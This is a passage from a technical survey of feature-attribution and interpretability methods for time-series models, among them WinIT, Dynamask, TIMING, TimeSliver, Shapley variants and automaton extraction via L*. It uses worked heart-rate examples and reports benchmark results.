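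The heart-rate example shows how much the scores depend on the generator. If the generator always substitutes 80, replacing all three readings changes the output at hour 3 by 25, while replacing the last two or only the last changes it by 15. The scores for the three readings are then 25 − 15 = 10, 15 − 15 = 0, and 15, the same as before.

But WinIT's generator predicts the missing readings from earlier ones. Suppose it predicts 80 when there are no earlier readings, repeats the earlier reading when there is one, and extends the line through them when there are two. If only hour 3 is replaced, the generator predicts 90, and the model's output falls from 25 to 20. If hours 2 and 3 are replaced, it predicts 70 for both, and the output falls to 0. Replacing all three readings also gives 0. The scores for hours 1, 2 and 3 are now 0, 20 and 5, so the middle reading scores highest even though the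 model does not use it.

The reading of 80 at hour 2 was a sign that the heart rate was climbing, which made the later 95 easier to predict. WinIT is defined to give credit for that information, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline give credit for the inputs that the model uses. A doctor could reasonably want either kind of score, but needs to know which one she is looking at.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on artificial data in which the outcome changed some time after a spike. WinIT scored 0.996 on the same precision-recall measure, while FIT scored 0.002. DeepLIFT, a general-purpose method that compares a network's internal signals with those for a baseline, scored 0.883 even though it was not designed for delays. On the data with hidden states, WinIT scored 0.260 and FIT 0.230.

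### Masks over the series

A method can also search for the best combination of readings to remove, instead of removing them one at a time or in stretches. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which learns a *mask*, a grid of scores between 0 and 1 for each feature at each timestep. A score of 1 keeps the reading, 0 replaces it, and anything in between blends the reading with its replacement. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) traces the idea to a method for images and describes the goal as hiding as much data as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original.

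Dynamask needs a trained model and the series to explain, and it learns a new mask for each case. It replaces a reading with a value based on the same feature at nearby times. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) applied Dynamask to hospital records and used a simple average of earlier values as the replacement. For the patient with readings of 70, 80 and 95, a mask that uses this average can hide the middle reading without changing the output, because replacing 80 with 70 leaves it at 25. Hiding the last reading would replace 95 with 75, the average of 70 and 80, and reduce the output to 5.

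Crabbé and van der Schaar reported that Dynamask outperformed earlier methods. In tests by Leung and colleagues, it did best on the data with hidden states, at 0.278, and scored about 0.50 on both spike datasets. The average rank it gave the correct reading there was perfect or nearly perfect, so the 0.50 score understates how well it found the spike.

A mask value shows how much a reading matters but not whether it raised or lowered the output. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) returned to integrated gradients and changed the path to get scores that also show direction. The baseline for time series is typically zero, so every reading shrinks towards zero at the same rate. Halfway along, the patient's 70, 80 and 95 have become 35, 40 and 47.5. Jang and colleagues object that the model may never have encountered such values in training. They also note that the readings keep their relation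 to one another, so the method never tests what happens when that relation is disrupted.

TIMING shrinks only some segments of the series and leaves the rest at their real values. If the chosen segment is the last hour, the halfway point is 70, 80 and 47.5. The score for feature d at time t is

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}=\mathbb{E}_M\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

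M is a random mask with 1 for each reading that shrinks and 0 for each that stays the same, and ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. A reading's score is an average over masks in which that reading shrinks. To save time, the method draws a new mask at each point along the path instead of computing a full path for every mask. The stand-in is still zero, and a sudden drop from 80 to 47.5 is hardly realistic, but the altered series is closer to the original overall.

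For last minus first, this makes no difference, because the derivatives are the same everywhere. TIMING and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give −70, 0 and 95. These scores also sum to 25, but the first reading's score is now negative, whereas it was positive with a baseline of 80. Integrated gradients guarantees that its scores sum to the change in output, but Jang and colleagues gave up that guarantee in TIMING.

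The TIMING paper tested its method on six real datasets by removing readings in order of absolute score, highest first, and adding up the changes in the prediction. It introduced this measure, arguing that the usual ones treat signed scores unfairly. TIMING came first on all six datasets, but its lead varied a lot. When removed readings were replaced with zero, it scored 1.578 on boiler data, compared with 0.752 for ordinary integrated gradients, but only 0.409 to 0.405 on freezer data.

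In another test on intensive-care data, integrated gradients scored 0.342, a version that masked isolated readings at random scored at most 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366. The standard errors were about 0.02, so this is only modest evidence that keeping whole segments together helps.

### Explaining a rise in risk between two times

A doctor who last saw a patient at noon and receives an alert at six wants to know why the predicted risk has risen since noon, which is a narrower question than why it is high. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) set out to explain the increase by attributing the difference between the predictions at two times to the readings that arrived in between.

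Their best-performing method, temporal integrated gradients, uses the patient's own past as the baseline. The baseline matches the real record up to the earlier time, then repeats the last known value of each measurement. For the patient with readings of 70, 80 and 95, the last-minus-first model returns 10 at hour 2 and 25 at hour 3. The baseline for explaining this increase is 70, 80 and 80, and the scores are 0, 0 and 15, with no credit for the first reading because the doctor already knew about it.

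Following the path between old and new values can also reveal an effect that small changes to the current value miss. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a patient has a temperature of 102 °F, and changing it slightly may hardly affect the predicted risk. But if the temperature was 98 °F at the doctor's last visit, the path crosses the fever threshold of 100.4 °F, where the prediction may be much more sensitive to temperature.

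The baseline also has to account for irregular measurements. A laboratory result often exists because a worried doctor ordered the test, so the order itself can predict a bad outcome. Hardt and colleagues kept the timing of all the measurements in the baseline and replaced only their values. This prevents the method from crediting a new value for the fact that someone took the measurement, but the model can still learn such associations. For example, the model associated a lung volume of 500 ml with high risk, although it is a normal value. Doctors commonly set ventilators to that volume, and more often in serious cases.

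For the evaluation, the researchers used records of more than 50,000 hospital stays to train and test models that predicted death in hospital. They calculated each patient's risk 12 hours after admission and then every two hours until hour 24. An alert went off if the risk had grown by at least half since hour 12 and had reached at least 20%. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts together. They judged whether each result that a method had selected was a sign that the patient had deteriorated, without knowing how the method had ranked the results.

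| Method | Share of top three results that raters accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Odds ratio, recent results only | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Attention, recent results only | 0.33 | 0.23–0.43 |
| Ordinary gradients, recent results only | 0.31 | 0.23–0.39 |
| Random choice of recent results | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |

The odds ratio, a simple statistic of how strongly a range of values is associated with death across all patients, did nearly as well as the best method. With only 40 alerts, their intervals overlap too much to show which is better. On a second task, detecting kidney injury, the definition of the condition determined which measurements counted as correct. Temporal integrated gradients ranked one of these measurements first in 55% of cases, compared with 53% for the odds ratio and 52% for ordinary gradients.

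One case suggests that temporal integrated gradients can pick out recent changes that the odds ratio misses, a difference that the averages may hide. The predicted risk for a patient with suspected sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio selected a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, all of which had been abnormal or unchanged before. Temporal integrated gradients also selected low urine output, along with two blood-pressure readings that were only somewhat low. These had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74, which called for urgent attention in this patient. The physician who described the case had to look up the earlier values to see the fall.

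The ratings provide little evidence about faithfulness because the raters judged whether a result was medically convincing, not whether the model had used it. Hardt and colleagues also point out that the model that triggered the alerts was separate from the models that produced the explanations. They left open whether the explanations would help doctors make decisions on a ward.

### A classifier with scores built in

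All the methods so far explain a model after training, and nearly all need something to put in place of a missing reading. *TimeSliver* instead uses a classifier whose structure makes it possible to compute how each part of the series contributed. The classifier takes a series with one or more variables, and the scores need no baseline.

The classifier first cuts the series into short overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways. A small network turns the segment into a list of learned numbers, Q. Separately, the classifier sorts the raw values into bins, such as low, medium and high, and records how often each bin occurs in the segment, giving a second list, Z. It then combines the two lists across all the segments:

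$$P_{ij}=\sum_k Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

Z_ki is the frequency of bin i in segment k, and Q_kj is the segment's jth learned number. A final linear layer turns the table P into a score for each class. Each entry in P is a sum over segments, so a segment's contribution to that entry is its own term in the sum.

The method checks whether increasing each entry in P would raise or lower the score of the predicted class. A segment's term counts as positive if it pushes the entry in the class's favour, and as negative if it pushes the other way. The method adds the two kinds separately, so a segment can have both a positive and a negative score. It also divides each term by the largest one of its kind, to stop segments with large raw values from dominating. The scores therefore rank the segments but do not add up to the output.

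On four artificial datasets with known answers, TimeSliver scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the precision-recall measure, while the best other method on each dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.96. On recordings of sleep, machine faults and animal sounds, the test measured the accuracy of new classifiers trained on only the highest-scoring timesteps. With up to 20% of the timesteps kept, TimeSliver led the next best method by 1% to 2%. The selected timesteps therefore contain information about the class, but because the test trains new classifiers, it cannot show whether the original classifier relied on those timesteps.

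The negative scores have been tested less. On the sleep recordings, hiding the 2% of timesteps with the most negative scores raised the predicted class's score by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients, although the results varied widely. On the other two datasets, the effect for both methods was close to zero or slightly in the wrong direction, possibly because few timesteps counted against the prediction.

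TimeSliver averaged 75.6% accuracy across 26 standard classification problems, slightly above the best competitor's 74.3%, even though people often expect a readable model to be less accurate. It did worse on some types of data, including audio, where it reached 55.2% and the best method reached 63.3%.

Summing over the segments makes the scores easy to compute but discards the order of the segments. With segments of one hour, the series 70, 80, 95 and 95, 80, 70 produce the same table P, so the classifier gives both the same output. Longer segments help because the small network can detect a rise from 80 to 95 within a segment. For tasks that depend on order over longer stretches, the designers add a code for each timestep's position before computing Q. They decide whether to include this code by comparing the classifier's accuracy with and without it.

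## Whether importance scores over time can be trusted

Shapley values gave the middle heart rate a score of 0, while WinIT, with a generator that extended trends, scored it 20. Each score was correct by its own method's definition, so checking such scores requires evidence from outside the method. Researchers mostly test the scores on data in which they planted the answer, delete the highest-scoring readings, or ask experts to judge the scores.

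### Planting the answer

*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for making test data, adds a short distinctive shape to a background signal and records the shape's location. A model learns to classify the resulting series, an attribution method scores each part, and the tester measures how well the high scores overlap with the recorded location. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which proposes a time-series classifier, includes a typical test. Each series in the test has 128 timesteps and four variables of random noise, with one or two shapes of 16 timesteps that determine the class. The test uses only series that the model classified correctly.

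When data contains a planted answer, a tester can check importance scores against it without altering the input. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) gives this as a reason for using planted data, because tests that alter real inputs depend on "protocol judgment calls".

A model may use only part of the shape planted in a synthetic test. If the shape lasts 16 hours and the network needs just the first four, a faithful explanation will mark only those four and lose points for missing the other twelve. Jang and colleagues object to synthetic tests for this reason. Testing only accurate models helps a little, but an accurate model can still rely on a shortcut. Writing the model by hand, as Sood and Craven did, avoids the problem, but a handwritten formula may be much easier to explain than a trained network.

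### Deleting the high-scoring readings

If a reading matters, removing it should change the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, describes two versions of this test. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only the top features are kept. The two can give conflicting results. For example, if either of two high readings is enough to trigger an alarm, removing one doesn't change the output, but keeping only that one still triggers the alarm. The taxonomy also lists a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output, but methods designed to make them add up pass it automatically.

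Deleting part of a series means replacing it with a stand-in value, which can make the series unrealistic. *GRAIL* (2026), which proposes another explanation method, therefore scores each method twice, once with a neutral stand-in and once with a plausible, regenerated one. The AnchorMoE paper instead retrains a separate classifier on only the 20% of timesteps ranked most important. As with TimeSliver, this cannot show what the original model relied on.

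The result of a deletion test also depends on what the tester measures afterward. Many tests measure the loss of accuracy, which depends on the true labels. Jang and colleagues point out that if a model has learned a misleading association, deleting the readings behind it can make the model more accurate. A method that correctly found those readings would then fail the test. They prefer to measure the change in the model's prediction.

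### Asking experts

*GRAIL* includes tests on heart traces on which cardiologists have marked the standard waves of each beat. Scores that fall on those waves are plausible, but they may not be faithful. If a network had learned to recognise electrical noise from one hospital's machines, a faithful explanation would point to the noise.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley values. Analysts rated one version clearest, but it is especially prone to creating impossible inputs because it draws each missing feature separately, as if no feature were related to any other.

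### The benchmark of 2020

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, combined planted answers with deletion. They made 70 synthetic datasets of series with 50 variables and 50 timesteps, or 2,500 cells per series. They generated the background with seven kinds of random process. To mark the important region, they usually added 1 to its cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region could be a fixed box in the middle, a box that moved from series to series, a few timesteps or a few variables.

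The study trained two kinds of recurrent network, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which slides short filters along the time axis. It then applied ten general-purpose methods, including integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values, and reported results for networks with over 95% accuracy.

The deletion test took the highest-scoring cells, up to a set share of the total score, and replaced them with fresh draws from the background process. The individual values stayed realistic, but no training series had half its box missing. The evaluation also measured precision (how much of the high scores fell on planted cells) and recall (how much of the planted region the high scores covered).

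Most methods found the right timesteps but gave high scores to nearly all the variables at those timesteps. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For one of the recurrent networks, deleting the highest-scoring cells did about as much damage as deleting random ones. On the convolutional network, plain gradients scored 0.331 on the combined precision-recall measure with the fixed box and 0.225 with the moving box. In both datasets, more than 35% of the cells were informative, so random picks would be right at least that often.

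The benchmark also gave evidence against relying on deletion alone. With the fixed box, deleting cells chosen by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, reduced accuracy faster than deleting those chosen by Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The areas under the accuracy curves were 64.0 for SmoothGrad and 68.3 for Deep SHAP, where a lower area is better because it reflects a faster fall. But SmoothGrad had lower precision than Deep SHAP, at 0.300 against 0.344. The pattern was the same with the moving box. Ismail and colleagues concluded that a steep fall in accuracy does not show that a method has found the features the model uses.

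They proposed a fix that can be added to any scoring method. It blanks one whole timestep, measures how much the full map of scores changes, and does the same for single variables at the timesteps that matter most. The final score is the product of the two changes. The fix improved the results for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 and from 0.225 to 0.335, but it requires recomputing the map up to 2,550 times for a series of this size. Scoring methods also worked well when the researchers gave the data to an image network or rearranged it as one long series with a single variable. They did not determine the mathematical cause.

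The results are six years old and do not cover methods such as WinIT or Dynamask. The benchmark also tests less about time than its name suggests, because a model could solve most of the datasets by averaging the values in the right region, without detecting any rise, duration or delay.

### When contributions cancel out

Deletion tests usually remove all the readings with the highest importance scores at once and compare the predictions before and after. According to Jang and colleagues, this penalises methods that correctly find readings with opposite effects.

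Suppose a model predicts a 70% risk of death. One reading raised the risk by 30 percentage points, another lowered it by 30, and two minor readings each raised it by 5. A perfect method ranks the first two highest. Removing them takes the risk from 70% to 40% and back to 70%, so the measured difference is zero. A poor method that ranks the two minor readings highest gets a difference of 10 points, and so scores better than the perfect method.

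The measure they used to test TIMING, the *cumulative prediction difference* (CPD), avoids this by adding up the changes as the tester removes one reading at a time:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its k highest-ranked readings, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute changes over all classes. If we count only the risk of death, the perfect method now gets 60 points and the poor one 10. A companion measure removes the lowest-ranked readings first, and for that measure a smaller total is better.

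The choice of measure changed the ranking of methods on intensive-care data. The table includes other recent methods for time series, namely ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++.

| Method | Share of predictions unchanged after deleting 10% of readings (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked with sign | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
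| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Both rows for integrated gradients use the same scores, sorted differently. Sorting by signed score does best on the usual test by a wide margin, because the deleted readings then all push the prediction in the same direction. This supports the criticism that the usual test favors deleting readings whose scores have the same sign.

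The older test is still useful when a doctor asks what is keeping the predicted risk high, because deleting the readings that raised it together is a reasonable check. The cumulative measure suits the broader question of which readings raised or lowered the risk. It still needs a substitute value for every deleted reading, and Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate its result by alternating positive and negative readings.

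### The recommendation benchmark of 2026

A recommendation system takes a person's history of videos or films and predicts what they will do next. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compared ten explanation methods on this kind of model. For one dataset, the task was to predict whether a user would watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds, given a history of 100 or 1,000 videos. For the other, it was to predict which film a user would choose next, given a history of 200 films.

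To avoid testing on unfamiliar inputs, they trained two copies of each network. They computed importance scores for the first copy, and trained the second with 5% of each history blanked at random so that it learned to handle gaps. They then sorted each history by the first copy's scores, divided it into 20 groups, and blanked one group at a time in the second copy. They measured the correlation between a group's average score and the probability that remained after blanking it, which would be −1 for a perfect method.

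On histories of 100 videos, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) scored −0.986, KernelSHAP −0.978, integrated gradients −0.972 and LIME −0.582. Raw attention weights from a plain transformer were an unreliable guide in these tests. They scored +0.930 on the video histories, meaning that blanking the videos with the most attention tended to hurt the prediction least, but −0.951 on the film data with the same kind of transformer.

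The paper's broader conclusion, that gradient methods are the most faithful, is less secure. It tested the standard gradient methods only on a convolutional network and the attention methods only on transformers, so the choice of network may explain part of the difference. Multiplying attention by gradients improved its result to −0.825 on the plain transformer, but this weakened to −0.308 with histories of 1,000 videos. Pandey and colleagues attribute the drop to attention spreading too evenly over long histories. But the same method reached −0.983 and −0.923 on two other transformers with histories of that length, so length alone can't be the cause.

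The test also has limits. It checks the first copy's scores against the second copy's behaviour, but two networks with the same design can rely on different parts of a history. Each correlation is calculated from 20 averages, which can hide many bad explanations of individual cases. Because the test blanks whole groups, opposite effects within a group can still cancel out. Pandey was also first author of TimeSliver, which was one of the methods tested and scored between −0.841 and −0.961.

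The near-perfect results are consistent with the poor ones from 2020. The newer benchmark uses a single score for each video or film and does not test whether a method can identify which features mattered. Ismail and colleagues had found that important features were harder to identify than important timesteps.

### Two readings and three models

A high score in the right place may still leave open how an input affected the output. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* sets a stricter standard, under which scores should separate direct effects from those that pass through another input. Its main example is a forecaster that sees two readings and predicts a third. The readings are autocorrelated:

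$$X^{(2)}=\delta X^{(1)}+\varepsilon$$

The number δ is not zero, and ε is random noise. Two possible forecasters are

$$f_1=\beta x^{(2)},\qquad f_2=\beta x^{(2)}+\gamma x^{(1)}$$

The first reading affects f₁ only by influencing the second reading, whereas f₂ also uses it directly. In another scenario there is no noise, so the second reading is always exactly δ times the first. The third forecaster belongs to this scenario:

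$$f_3=\beta x^{(2)}+\gamma\,(x^{(2)}-\delta x^{(1)})$$

The bracket is zero for every case in the data, so f₃ and f₁ always give the same forecast there.

The preprint represents a model as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. An arrow runs from an input to the forecast if the input adds information about the forecast when all the other inputs are known. An explanation's graph has an arrow for each importance score above a threshold. The explanation is *DAG-faithful* if its graph implies the same independencies as the model's.

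Two conditions follow from this. On-manifold evaluation requires identical scores for two models that agree on all inputs that can occur. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. According to the preprint, the first reading should therefore score zero under f₁ and f₃ but not under f₂.

| Method | Score of first reading under f₁ | Under f₂ | Under f₃ |
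|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradients | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

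The preprint concludes that no existing method of this kind can guarantee both conditions, and it regards WinIT, FIT and Dynamask as the most promising starting points. But WinIT and FIT gave the first reading a score of zero every time, and a method that always returned zero would also get two of the three cases right. The marking is also uneven, since TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ counts as a false arrow and Dynamask's 0.01 under f₂ as a correct one.

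### Plain autocorrelation does not fool KernelSHAP

The preprint's abstract attributes confusion between direct and indirect effects to autocorrelation, but KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods handle f₁ and f₂ correctly even though the readings in that scenario are autocorrelated. Only ShapTime clearly mistakes an indirect effect for a direct one, by crediting the first reading under f₁. WinIT and FIT also fail, but because they miss the direct effect in f₂.

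Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a formula that accounts for this. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, and the stand-ins for missing inputs come from the whole dataset regardless of the known inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where βᵢ is the input's weight in the model and μᵢ its average. The first reading has no weight in f₁, so it scores zero however strongly the readings are correlated. In f₃ its weight is −γδ, so it does not. The gradient scores in the table imply that γ and δ are both 0.5 in size. If the first reading also follows a standard normal distribution, the formula predicts average absolute scores of 0.40 under f₂ and 0.20 under f₃, almost exactly what KernelSHAP returned.

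The preprint's proof uses the average forecast among cases that share a given first reading, a quantity KernelSHAP does not calculate. Under f₁, that average changes with the first reading because a high first reading tends to come with a high second one. The proof applies to *conditional* Shapley values, which draw the stand-ins from cases that resemble the known inputs, but not to *marginal* ones, which draw them from the whole dataset. The preprint's sketch of a theorem about SHAP nevertheless covers both. Marginal values are also common in practice. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use them by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

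### When one reading fixes the other

For the remaining function, f₃, KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all give the first reading a score that the preprint calls false. Suppose a faulty monitor always copies the first hour's heart rate into the second hour, so δ is 1. If β is 1 and γ is 2, f₁ and f₃ both output 80 for a patient with two readings of 80.

Neither reading adds anything once the other is known. According to the preprint, the first reading should have no arrow because it adds nothing to the second. By the same definition, the second should have no arrow either, and the graph would show neither reading affecting the forecast. The preprint still draws an arrow from the second reading, and its table includes no check of that reading's score.

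The first condition leads to the same difficulty. A fourth model, which multiplies the first reading by βδ and ignores the second, agrees with f₁ on every case in the data. The two models must therefore receive identical scores, even though they use different readings. Giving all the credit to the second reading would require looking at f₁'s formula, which the condition forbids.

The verdict on f₃ also depends on the second reading being an exact copy of the first. Multiplied out, f₃ is (β + γ)x⁽²⁾ − γδx⁽¹⁾, which has the same form as f₂. If the second reading contains even a tiny amount of noise, there is an arrow from the first reading to f₃ under the preprint's definition. KernelSHAP's score would hardly change, but a non-zero score would now count as correct rather than wrong. Exact copies do occur in real records, for example when software repeats the last laboratory result until a new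 one arrives, but they are a special case and not what people usually mean by autocorrelation.

Despite these objections, the preprint is right that a single score per reading cannot record which other input an effect passed through. It proposes a larger table, with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time. For 76 variables over 48 hours, that makes 277,248 entries for each hour of the forecast. The preprint acknowledges that people could not read such a table directly, and it leaves open how to compute entries that meet both conditions.

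### True to the model or true to the data

Whether f₃'s non-zero score is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers had argued about this for static features well before the preprint. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended marginal Shapley values. In their example, two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the first input. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give each input 0.25, although the model ignores the second. Marginal values give 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

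The example also shows that computing Shapley values on-manifold would not meet the preprint's conditions. Conditional Shapley values are the same for f₁ and f₃, as the first condition requires, but they violate the second by splitting the credit between the two readings.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argued for the other side, using the device behind f₃. Adding a term that is always zero on real data changes a model's formula but not its predictions on that data. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. Conditional scores were similar for both networks. In principle, a company could make the same kind of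 adjustment to hide discrimination.

Impossible inputs also caused errors. Frye and colleagues built a detector for outliers in which five of 20 features broke the usual pattern. Marginal values failed to rank those five highest in about a quarter of explanations with little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values made far fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the application, and tested each where they expected it to do well. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features and replaced the top ones with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, which would make it more useful to a rejected applicant. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the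 40 because it gave some credit to related genes that the model had left out.

If a high heart rate at hour 1 caused the high one at hour 2, a doctor might want the score for hour 1 to include its indirect effect on the prediction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that marginal Shapley values leave this effect out, and proposes a version that includes it. That version requires knowing what causes what, which clinical records rarely show.

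A score of zero for the first reading describes f₃ well as long as the faulty monitor keeps copying. Once the hospital repairs it, a patient whose heart rate goes from 80 to 95 will get 95 from f₁ and 125 from f₃, because f₃ responds to rises and the old data contained none. An engineer could learn of this response before the repair from KernelSHAP's non-zero score, but not from any score that depends only on the old data.

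## Stating learned patterns as rules, automata and temporal logic

Suppose a model reads a string of bits and returns 1 if the number of ones is even and 0 if it is odd. For 101101, which contains four ones, it returns 1. Flipping any single bit would change the answer, so no bit matters more than another.

Shapley values reflect this. If each missing bit is replaced with 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, the expected output is 0.5 whenever at least one bit is missing. Only the last bit restored changes the output, from 0.5 to 1. Each of the six bits comes last in a sixth of the possible orders, so each scores 0.5/6, or about 0.083. These scores are correct, but nobody could tell from six equal numbers that the model distinguishes even from odd.

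A machine with two states, Even and Odd, explains the model completely. It starts in Even, switches state when it reads a 1 and stays where it is when it reads a 0. If it finishes in Even, the answer is 1. On 101101 it passes through Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, Odd and Even. The same description works for a string of any length. A *finite automaton* is a machine like this, with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them as it reads a sequence.

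### Extracting an automaton from a network

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to obtain automata from trained recurrent networks. L\* learns from a "teacher", here the network, through two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* tests whether a complete automaton agrees with the teacher on every string. If it doesn't, the teacher must return a *counterexample*, a string on which the two differ.

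For the even-ones model, L\* needs five membership queries. The model accepts the empty string (zero is even) and 0, but rejects 1, so L\* creates a second state for strings like 1. The model rejects 10, so a 0 must leave the machine in the second state, and it accepts 11, so another 1 must return the machine to the first. Both states now have a destination for both bits, so L\* submits the two-state machine as an equivalence query, which confirms that the machine is correct.

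L\* uses counterexamples to correct a machine that is too simple. Suppose a network accepts a string only if it contains an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. It rejects both 0 and 1, so L\* initially assigns them to the same state. The resulting two-state machine accepts 10, which the network rejects. After this counterexample, L\* gives 0 and 1 separate states. A second counterexample, 011, leads to another split, which produces the correct four-state machine.

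Membership queries are easy, because the network can simply classify the string. Equivalence queries are the hard part, since nobody can try infinitely many strings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which extends the approach to transformers, calls them generally intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states:

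1. Treat the whole space of possible hidden states as one region.
2. Starting from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each symbol and record which region the new hidden state falls into. The regions and the moves between them form the rough automaton.
3. Follow the same strings through the rough automaton and the one L\* proposed. If the network classifies one of these strings differently from the proposal, return it as a counterexample.
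4. If one region matches two different states of the proposal, find an ending that the proposal treats differently in those two states. Add it to the strings that led there and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposal, return the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, so split it and go back to step 2.

The first split divides the space into many regions, and each later split adds one. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not prove that the network behaves the same way, because both automata could miss the same behaviour. But every counterexample is genuine, since the network classified it, and every state in the final automaton corresponds to a real difference in how the network treats some inputs.

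Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on seven standard languages of zeros and ones, whose automata have at most five states. It recovered the right automaton from each trained network in under two seconds. They then trained networks to imitate random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet, and another network to recognise simple email addresses.

| Network | States in the extracted automata | Agreement with the network |
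|---|---|---|
| Ten-state languages, hidden size 50 | 11, 11 and 155 | 99.8–99.9% |
| Ten-state languages, hidden size 100 | 11, 10 and 11 | 99.9–100% |
| Ten-state languages, hidden size 500 | 10, 10 and 10 | 99.9–100% |
| Email addresses | 134 | Nearly random |

The high agreement held even for strings of 1,000 letters. In a larger set of 54 experiments, 36 produced an automaton for exactly the language that the researchers had trained the network on. In one of the others, the method stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older technique, which divides every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, did much worse. It could not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

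The email network had classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method did not produce a usable explanation of what the network had learned. After 178 seconds it proposed the automaton with 134 states, then timed out while trying to improve it. With an alphabet of 38 characters, that automaton had 5,092 transitions, and it matched the network's classifications hardly better than chance.

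A test with balanced parentheses went better. No finite automaton can handle parentheses nested to unlimited depth, but after each counterexample L\* built an automaton that handled one more level, up to a depth of eight. The final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers searched for counterexamples with random strings instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, even though that network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

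The method therefore seems better at showing that a network has learned the wrong rule than at explaining the rule it did learn. Liu and Zhang argue that extracted automata grow too large for people to understand and that most applications are still limited to toy networks. They were promoting a different approach, but the email network supports their point.

Continuous measurements such as heart rate are also difficult, because L\* needs a finite alphabet. An analyst could sort each reading into low, normal or high, but with 76 features that gives 3⁷⁶ (about 1.8 × 10³⁶) possible symbols for each hour, and L\* has to try every symbol from every state. The automaton also cannot show changes within a category, such as a rise from 76 to 89 when "high" starts at 90.

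### Finding the window and testing the order

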